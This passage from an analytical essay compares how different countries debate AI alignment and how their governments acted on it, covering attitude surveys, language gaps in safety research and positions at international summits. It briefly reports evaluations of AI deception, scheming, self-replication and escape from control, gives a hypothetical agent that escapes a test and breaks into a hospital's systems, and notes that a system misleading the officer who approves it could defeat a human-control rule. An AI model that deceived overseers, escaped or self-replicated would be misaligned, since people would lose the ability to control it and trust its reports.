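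A pilot survey of 373 people tested the premise. Participants saw seven pictures in which arrows of different sizes showed how strongly a person and the environment influence each other, and chose the one closest to their ideal. Scores ran from 1, where the environment strongly influences the person, to 7, where the person strongly influences the environment. European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese participants 3.62.

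The main survey used answers from 348 people. Each read about one of six imaginary AI systems, such as one that manages a home or monitors endangered animals, and then described their ideal version of it.

| Measure | European American | African American | Chinese | Variation explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of controlling the AI (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of feeling connected to it (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
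| Preference for an AI that can influence people (1 to 2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 33% |

The last measure combines nine choices between a more passive AI and a more active one. Seventy-six per cent of the Chinese participants wanted the AI to have autonomy, compared with 28 per cent of European Americans. The shares who wanted it to have feelings and emotions were 82 and 24 per cent. About half of the Chinese participants preferred an AI that deals with people on its own terms.

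These differences are large, but the smallest is about control, which matters most for alignment. The Chinese average of 3.72 is still well above the middle of the scale. Chinese participants wanted connection as well as control. They were thinking about household and office software, and none of the questions was about a system that could outwit its makers.

Another weakness, usual in cross-cultural surveys, is that the groups differed in more than culture. The Chinese participants, recruited in Beijing, were about nine years younger on average than the European Americans, and 70 per cent of them were men, compared with 46 per cent of the European Americans. The differences in their answers remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, but they accept that something they did not measure could still be responsible.

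Chinese research and policy do not follow the pattern. If this cultural difference shaped them, we would expect Chinese experts to care less about control than Americans do, but Ji and colleagues' survey and Xi Jinping's speeches both treat human control as essential. Yamakawa's proposals for symbiosis fit the theory better, but he is one researcher with a few colleagues, and older surveys did not find the Japanese public unusually fond of robots.

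*Conditional Values* (2026) offers a rival to the East–West account. It found that a general belief in the benefits of science and technology predicted people's attitudes to AI better than anything else. Removing the question about this belief made the statistical model slightly worse at telling supporters of AI from opponents, lowering its score by about 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The link held in most settings, though its strength varied.

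On this account, an engineer in Munich and one in Shenzhen who both trust science may agree with each other about AI more than either agrees with a neighbour who distrusts science. The finding fits a cultural explanation and an economic one about equally well. People may learn to trust science from the society around them, and they may also trust it because they grew up while new technology was making their families richer.

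### Language and access to the debate

Published safety research concentrates heavily on English. For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 300 papers from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics between 2020 and 2024. They chose papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, removed the 28 per cent that were on other topics, and recorded which languages the rest studied.

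In 2020, there were five more papers on English alone than papers on other languages. By 2024, there were 83 more, because research on other languages had grown far more slowly. Chinese was the second most studied language, appearing about a tenth as often as English. The imbalance was greatest in research on alignment and on attacks that bypass a model's safeguards.

Of the English-only papers, 50.6 per cent never mentioned that they were about English, whereas all the remaining papers named their languages. Many researchers evidently treat a result in English as a result about language models in general.

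A model that is safe in English may be less safe in other languages. Yong and colleagues reproduce an earlier test in which OpenAI's first ChatGPT model scored 99.0 for harmlessness in English, 91.9 in Chinese, 86.3 in French, 85.3 in German, 79.0 in Japanese and 62.6 in Bengali. Current models are probably better, but Yong and colleagues checked 24 leading models and found that 20 supported many languages, while only five came with a report of safety training and testing in several languages.

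The survey counts the languages that researchers studied, not the countries they worked in. A team in Beijing that tests a model in English adds to the English total, so the survey can't establish that few Chinese people work on safety. Its figures do show that a researcher in Tokyo who wants to test a model in Japanese will find fewer existing tests and less earlier work to build on. Institutions also contribute to this shortage. Papers on a single language other than English were 46 per cent more likely than English-only papers to appear at workshops, which are usually less prestigious than the main conferences.

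Language could explain why some communities seem unconcerned, if it has kept people away from the main ideas in AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts know little about these ideas, and that those who know least worry least. The 2023 Tokyo conference supports this explanation, since most respondents left it concerned.

But causation could run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern. The median estimate of extinction risk was 9 per cent among participants who had thought a lot about the question and 5 per cent among those who had thought little about it.

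Language also cannot explain the views of the best-informed sceptics. LeCun debated Bostrom's argument with Russell in English and still rejected it. Chinese readers have had plenty of access to the arguments through the media coverage that Duff studied, and Asian-educated researchers gave the higher estimate of extinction risk. Access probably affects how soon newcomers hear the arguments much more than it affects whether experts accept them.

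### Employers and donors

Field and colleagues found that views differed more clearly by employer than by country. Researchers at the leading AI companies took explosive growth in AI capabilities more seriously than academics did. Only nine of the 25 interviewees were academics, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, it could explain part of what look like national differences, because France, Germany and Japan have few companies that train the most capable models, and a larger share of their AI researchers therefore work at universities and public institutes.

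People at AI companies see unreleased models before anyone else, which could make them better judges of how fast AI is progressing. But they also own shares whose value depends on rapid progress, and someone who already believed in rapid progress would be more likely to apply for a job there.

Funding explains the size of a research community better than it explains its members' opinions. The independent researchers whom Koskinen saw leave the field in Japan were concerned about the risk but lacked funding. The number of safety papers from China grew quickly with almost no independent funding, because universities and a state-backed laboratory employed the researchers.

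Funders also influence what researchers measure. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both American, paid for the survey by Grace and colleagues, and their interests help explain why there are three rounds of comparable data on extinction. Technology assessors in Karlsruhe would probably have asked more about liability and lost skills, and might have found different gaps between continents. The funding does not mean that the answers are biased, since the invitation described the topic only vaguely and most participants had not thought much about it before.

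### Political limits

Restrictions on speech cannot explain why French, German, Japanese and Korean researchers differ from Americans, since all of them can publish what they like about AI. The restrictions do matter in China and Russia, though more narrowly than outsiders may assume. Chinese leaders now discuss loss of control in public, so a Chinese scientist can warn about it without defying them. The restrictions affect whom people can blame more than whether they can warn, as the Chinese editors' cuts to Amodei's essay suggest.

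The main Chinese risk assessment has no category for concentration of power, which was among the worries that Field and colleagues' interviewees raised most often. Censorship could explain the omission, since the category would cover a government using AI to entrench its own power. But the safety frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 had no such category either. The omission could also come from a habit among engineers of testing only what a model can do.

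Caution may also affect survey answers. A student in Beijing who says AI will do more good than harm may believe it, or may be giving the answer that agrees with national policy. But the question is hardly sensitive, and optimism is just as common in Southeast Asian countries with quite different governments.

### Misunderstanding or disagreement?

In 2020, a group of scholars who had consulted colleagues in Europe and East Asia proposed a further explanation. They argued that people underestimate how much of the mistrust between East and West over AI comes from misunderstanding rather than real disagreement about values.

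One of their examples is the translation of China's 2017 plan for AI, which aimed to make the country "a primary AI innovation center of the world" by 2030. Some English versions rendered this as "the world's primary AI innovation center", and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told an audience that China intended to dominate the industry. Another is the social credit system, which Western commentators described as a single score for every citizen, although it was a collection of separate schemes. Chinese readers tended to treat American views on privacy as the views of the whole West.

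The scholars accepted that some disagreements are deep, especially about the individual and the state. They replied that people can agree on a rule for different reasons. Buddhists and Western liberals, for example, can both support human rights. They recommended better translations, joint research and conferences that rotate between continents.

Technical work since then largely supports them. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assesses models for seven kinds of risk:

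- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical dangers
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that escapes human control
- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The risks in the framework would all be familiar to a Californian laboratory. Each has two thresholds: a yellow line that gives early warning and a red line that marks an unacceptable level. As of July 2025, no model had crossed a red line. Most stayed below the yellow line for deception and self-replication, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had crossed it. Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that the assessment covered about 20 Chinese and Western models and that its findings were similar to those of Western researchers. He based his claim that China cares about the same risks on this assessment.

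The resemblance has lasted. Shanghai AI Lab's 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, examines five of these areas in more detail and adds tests of whether one model can persuade another and whether agents go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing has its own tests, which Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present in *ForesightSafety Bench*. Several of these researchers also belong to a Beijing laboratory with "superalignment" in its name, a word OpenAI made popular in 2023. In November 2026, staff of Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, published a framework for open models (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

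These similarities count against a strong cultural explanation, because researchers from supposedly different traditions chose nearly the same dangers to test for. They are weaker evidence that both sides already shared the same values, because Concordia AI, which helped write the Shanghai framework, had taken earlier categories from an American researcher. Chinese scientists may have read the Western lists, found them convincing and adopted them, which would support the view that access to the debate explains the differences.

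*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that Chinese developers acknowledged the Western practice of testing for dangerous capabilities but had not adopted it systematically. They understood the idea, so translation was not the obstacle. More likely reasons are competition, a shortage of chips and the lack of a legal duty to test, all of which are institutional.

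The 2020 argument mostly gives examples of people imagining a difference that was not there, whereas Colville's criticism of Clark is about an imagined agreement. Better translation would correct both mistakes, but correcting the second would make the two sides look further apart.

Some disagreements remain even when people understand each other. Participants in *Lost in Translation* (2026) said that supposedly universal frameworks for AI ethics often fail elsewhere because they rest on particular assumptions about harm, fairness and what is appropriate. They also blamed institutions that leave little room to adapt the rules, and inequalities in who takes part in writing them. Their complaints therefore support both the cultural and the institutional explanations. For example, an official in Jakarta may understand a Californian definition of fairness, think it wrong for Indonesia, and have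 no seat on the committee that could change it.

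## Whether the differences show up in international positions

Researchers in Shanghai and California now test models for much the same dangers, but their governments can take quite different positions abroad. Diplomats and economic officials write most international texts on AI, and they have to consider allies, companies and elections. If a country's debate about alignment influences its foreign policy, some of what its government signs, proposes or opposes should be hard to explain by those interests.

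### What the four governments signed

| Text | China | Japan | France | Germany | Closest wording to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | Not a G7 member | Yes | Yes | Yes | Models "making copies of themselves" |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
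| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | AI able "to evade human oversight" |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, while it chaired the G7. On 30 October the members published a voluntary code of conduct that asks companies developing advanced AI to look for risks such as help with weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Alignment researchers worry about self-copying too, but the code has no general passage on loss of control and nothing like Yamakawa's symbiosis. The G7's leaders have since given the process less attention. Officials updated its reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders left it out of the texts they adopted at Évian the next month, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening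 US-China divide*.

All four governments joined *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, two days after the G7 published its code. The declaration attributes "substantial risks" from the most capable models to deliberate misuse or to the problems of control and alignment quoted in the table, and accepts that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic". It also covers fairness, bias and privacy, and lets each country classify risks according to its "national circumstances". A French ethicist and a Chinese safety researcher could both approve of it, and no government had to change its policy.

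The wording became more specific at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU agreed on a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU on a longer ministerial statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers recognised that a model might escape oversight through "manipulation and deception or autonomous replication and adaptation", according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). They also promised to work together on thresholds for severe risk. Japan, France and Germany signed the summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China attended the ministers' meetings but did not sign, as MLex reported in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

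China had accepted similar language about control six months earlier, so that language was probably not the obstacle. Chinese officials may have been unwilling to set thresholds in a group full of American allies, but this is a guess.

The French hosts called the next meeting, in February 2025, the AI *Action* Summit, and gave investment, jobs and energy a large place in the programme. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused, according to Business Standard (2025). The signatories used one sentence to praise the safety work at Bletchley and Seoul, and did not mention loss of control. Britain complained that the statement did too little about national security, while the American vice president, JD Vance, warned in his Paris speech against excessive regulation. A refusal to sign could therefore mean that a government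 wanted either more attention to danger or less.

India's AI Impact Summit followed in New Delhi in February 2026. Safe and trusted AI was one of its seven themes, alongside economic development, science and wider access to computing power. More than 80 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that favours secure and trustworthy AI in general terms, but they did not agree on any limits for systems that people might be unable to control.

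In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva and invited all 193 member states. Human oversight was on the agenda, and a scientific panel led by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa reported that methods for reliably controlling AI agents were lagging behind what the agents could do. The panel deliberately recommended no policies. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom, while the US representative talked about adoption and growth.

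More than 1,500 written submissions came in before the meeting, from groups that included governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Tanner and colleagues report that only governments ranked capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computing power, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. The governments' ranking combines rich and poor countries, so we can't tell from it what Japan or Germany wanted.

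### A network without "safety" in its name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. Japan and France were members, Germany took part only through the EU, and China was not included. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the United States had turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

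The new name describes what the members do but not why, so an American official whose superiors dislike the word "safety" can keep working with a Japanese institute that still uses it. The change is better evidence of politics in Washington and London than of opinion in Tokyo or Paris, and the members can run the same tests under either name. However, the ministers in Seoul had promised to decide which results are too dangerous, and a network for measurement does not have to do that.

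### The three-country paper

Less than three weeks after Bletchley, France, Germany and Italy sent their EU partners a joint paper on the AI Act. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. The three governments instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. They would face no penalties at first, though the EU could add some later if companies kept breaking the code.

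The paper's main argument was that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself. That is true of a model that selects job applicants, which would do little harm if it recommended films instead, but much less true of a model that resists being switched off, which would be dangerous in almost any use. At Bletchley, the same three governments had attributed the danger to the models' capabilities.

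Parliament's negotiators did not accept the paper. In December the two sides agreed on fairly light duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most capable. France, Germany and Italy approved the final text in February 2024.

Both France and Germany had a company to protect. Former digital minister Cédric O advised Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, and lobbied against strict rules. Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg had just announced more than $500 million in funding from investors including some of Germany's best-known companies. Italy had no comparable developer, so protecting a domestic company explains only two of the three signatures. A general fear of falling further behind the United States would explain all three.

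### What China has proposed

Chinese diplomats were calling for human control of AI before the British summit. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", in remarks that MIRI collected. In October the foreign ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative, in which it asked developers to keep AI always under human control and supported talks at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. The ministry also objected to exclusive groups and to technological barriers that hold other countries back, an obvious reference to American limits on chip sales.

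The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 has more detail on safety. According to Concordia AI, it proposes shared testing platforms whose results other countries would recognise, a system for sharing threat information, more interpretability research, and safety guidelines for open-source developers. The proposals are sensible, and most would suit the network of institutes that left China out. But the World AI Conference published the plan, not the central government directly, and no ministry publicly took responsibility for carrying it out.

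At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. By the summer of 2026, a year later, 29 countries had signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to Tanner and colleagues. Asia Times (2026) counts 28 partners, mainly from the Global South, so the higher figure probably includes China. WAICO's stated aims were to deepen cooperation on innovation, reduce the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate governance.

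In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), the speech that marked WAICO's founding, Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, and offered 30 countries an AI system for weather warnings. This is mostly capacity-building, which governments had ranked first in the UN's consultation. WAICO may eventually do serious work on loss of control, but a country could join just for the training and weather warnings.

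Xi also raised two issues that are more familiar from AI discussions in Tokyo and Berkeley. He asked how people should "get along with thinking machines", which is closer to the idea of coexistence than anything in Japan's official texts. He also said that "humanity's common values" should shape the values of AI. This describes value alignment without using the term, but the phrase is also Xi's political slogan, which Chinese officials contrast with what they regard as Western claims to universal values. Deciding whose values count is therefore as hard for him as for an AI company in San Francisco.

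### The talks with the United States

China and the United States agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva the following May, according to Fudan University. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. In November 2024, however, Presidents Xi and Biden both affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

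Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival to Anthropic's announcement in April that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release it publicly. If they are right, the two governments agreed to talk because of a new hacking threat, after years of argument about alignment had not persuaded them to.

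China and the US held the first round of talks in September, within their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They announced this in almost identical sentences, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

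The White House said the two leaders had chosen the term "super intelligence" together, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump's administration uses the term for AI in general. The American and Chinese announcements describe the same meetings, but a reader comparing them could wrongly conclude that Washington is worried about the machines in Bostrom's book and Beijing only about ordinary software.

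EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) finds no public statement of who would staff the incident channel, which incidents deserve a warning, or what either side should do after receiving one. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick call could prevent Chinese officials from treating the break-in as an attack, but only if American officials had already decided that such an event was worth reporting.

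Trump and Xi took very different public positions on AI when they met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then announced that the two leaders had agreed neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. The agreement also covers only part of the problem, because a system that misleads the officer who approves its plan would still satisfy the rule.

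The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Competition has continued, and in the week of the Shenzhen meeting the American commerce department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips.

Observers disagree about how ambitious the talks should be. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two sides to exchange technical methods without bargaining. They take this from Matt Sheehan, who suggests "parallel" action, in which each country adopts the protections it wants anyway. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some limits on both countries' AI. Sheehan's approach is more realistic while trust is so low. But parallel action will not help much if a laboratory skips tests because its foreign rival does, since each side would be waiting for the other.

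### Running the test

| Country | What one would expect from its debate | What its government did | Other interests that lead to the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Warnings about control, but development first | Called for human control from 2023; stayed out of the Seoul thresholds; founded WAICO | Catching up; distance from American-led groups; success of its open models |
| Japan | Human-centred ethics and perhaps coexistence | Led a voluntary G7 code; signed every main summit text | Alliance with the United States; wish to attract AI investment |
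| France | Doubts about superintelligence; concern for rights and independence | Backed self-regulation; moved the summit towards investment and inclusion | Mistral; catching up |
| Germany | Precaution, human responsibility and attention to how people use AI | Backed self-regulation, then approved the AI Act | Aleph Alpha and industry; EU membership |

Each government's record roughly resembles part of its country's debate. But the interests in the last column would lead to nearly the same record, so the resemblance does little to prove that the debate influenced it. The useful evidence comes from cases where ideas and interests would lead to different positions.

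#### Japan

Coexistence, the most distinctive idea in the Japanese debate, had no visible effect on the country's diplomacy. Any cautious, business-friendly G7 member could have produced the Hiroshima code. Japan's own AI law, which has no penalties, follows the same voluntary approach. A wish to stay close to Washington and attract foreign companies would explain both.

The Bletchley signatories used the official phrase "human-centric", and European officials use it too, though it may come from Japanese ethics. A negotiator unfamiliar with Yamakawa's work would probably have signed the same documents.

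#### Germany

Germany appears to be the clearest case of contradiction. Its Ethics Council insisted on human responsibility in March 2023, but that November its government asked the EU not to impose binding duties on the companies that build the largest models.

The contradiction is smaller than it first appears. German technology assessors start from how people use a technology, so an official trained in this approach could easily accept that the danger lies in the application. The volunteers and researchers who worry about a model's own goals would object, but they had little influence in Berlin in 2023. Assessors also care a great deal about liability, however, so industry's interests better explain why the government wanted to spare developers penalties.

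EU membership also explains some of Germany's record. All the member states voted for the EU to endorse the Paris statement, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), so Germany's support is weak evidence about German philosophy. But membership cannot explain the three-country paper, in which Germany tried to change what the EU was about to do.

Germany's later choices are also hard to interpret as precaution. In June 2026 it decided to found a safety institute, after a public scare about attacks on German banks. The same month it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Fear of hackers and of dependence on China would be enough to explain both decisions, without any influence from the Ethics Council.

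#### France

France's summit was fairly predictable from the French debate, though it is often treated as a betrayal of the work begun at Bletchley. The country's best-known scientists doubted the danger, its officials wanted to reduce dependence on American companies, and its ethics tradition favoured inclusion and sustainability, which are both in the title of the Paris statement. But the same approach also suited Mistral's interests, so it is unclear from the summit whether those interests or the French debate explain France's position.

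The OpinionWay poll later found that the public was warier, but public opinion seems to have mattered less here than on child safety, where parents can easily picture the harm. Few French voters choose a president because of AI policy, and Macron could offer them investment and jobs in return for the risks. On child safety, the G7 leaders at Évian called for chatbots that adapt to a child's age and for measures against AI-generated images of sexual abuse. These proposals reflect the concerns of French ethicists more than the interests of Mistral, although American and British ministers support similar protections without a French ethics tradition.

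France also kept some of the safety agenda. It announced INESIA shortly before the summit, and Bengio's international report on AI safety was part of the preparations. The French government did not deny that frontier models need testing, but it gave the subject less attention than Britain had.

#### China

China's leaders warn of losing control of AI while its laboratories release models that nobody can later withdraw, and these positions seem to contradict each other. In his Shanghai speech, Xi both gave this warning and supported open source.

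The two positions are compatible if current models are not yet capable enough to escape. An official could reasonably support open models today and plan to restrict a more capable one later. To make that plan credible, the government would need to specify in advance which abilities would lead it to restrict a model. Even Framework 3.0 does not do this.

Commercial and diplomatic interests explain China's openness well. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that Chinese companies have used open models to spread their technology at home and abroad. NPR reported in *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) that these models are often cheaper than their American rivals and particularly attractive in developing countries. In the United States, the Trump administration's 2025 action plan also encouraged open models for their strategic value.

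The warnings themselves are harder to explain by self-interest. A country that is catching up has an obvious reason to demand chips and training places, but less reason to describe misbehaving models in a framework meant mainly for domestic use. The hope that fear will slow down the leading country may influence the speeches abroad, but it explains the domestic documents poorly, because those are addressed to Chinese companies, which would be the ones to slow down.

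#### The United States as a check

The American record is a reason not to put too much weight on any country's research debate when explaining its international positions. No country has more alignment researchers or has spent more on the subject. Under Biden, the government signed the texts at Bletchley and Seoul. Under Trump, it refused to sign in Paris and told other leaders in Shenzhen that it opposed strict regulation. The position changed because an election replaced the officials who were listening to American researchers, not because the researchers had changed their minds about alignment.

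France, Germany and Japan also changed leaders or coalitions in these years, so a single signature may reflect one minister's preferences. This is less of a problem in China, where Xi Jinping has been in power throughout, which may be one reason China's official statements look more consistent than any other country's.

### How ideas reach officials

The best evidence that debate affects policy comes from inside China. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has traced several Chinese AI rules to their origins. He describes a funnel in which public problems and Party ideology set the direction. Scholars, journalists and companies argue about solutions, and officials then turn some of those ideas into regulations.

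In one of his examples, a Chinese magazine published a long investigation in 2020 into food couriers who rode dangerously because an algorithm kept shortening their delivery times. After a public outcry, the internet regulator included protections for these workers in the rules on recommendation algorithms it wrote the following year, although this had not been its main concern. In another, Tencent promoted the neutral phrase "deep synthesis" instead of "deepfake", and the regulator used the phrase in the title of its rules on synthetic media.

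Chinese leaders also hear from people who worry about losing control of frontier AI. Zheng Nanning, a leading computer scientist, briefed the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, on AI in April 2025. Three months later, he warned publicly at a conference that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". It is not publicly known whether he raised this risk with the Politburo. Concordia AI reports that an official of China's main planning agency, speaking at the same conference, singled out Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law as a leading example of Chinese thinking on safety.

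Sheehan traces finished regulations back to the ideas behind them. Ideas that officials ignored leave no regulation to trace, so his method cannot show how often experts get their way. His clearest cases also involve harm that the public could already see, such as exhausted couriers and faked videos. China has had no comparable scandal over loss of control of AI and has no similar rule to prevent it.

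Recital 110 of the EU AI Act repeats the Bletchley phrase about "alignment with human intent" almost word for word, along with the Hiroshima code's concern about models that copy themselves. The drafters introduced these as risks that "international approaches" had identified. The word "alignment" therefore entered French and German law through a British summit, and the concern about self-copying through a process led by Japan. The French and German debates contributed little to either. A recital is not binding on its own, but the EU's later code of practice covers loss of control in much more detail.

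This route probably works best for subjects on which a government has no settled view. Negotiators with a deadline will borrow acceptable wording from a text their country has already signed, and specialists can then build on it. The route works much less well when someone powerful stands to lose money. France and Germany accepted the sentence about alignment at Bletchley without difficulty, but within three weeks they opposed the binding duties that would have given it some effect.
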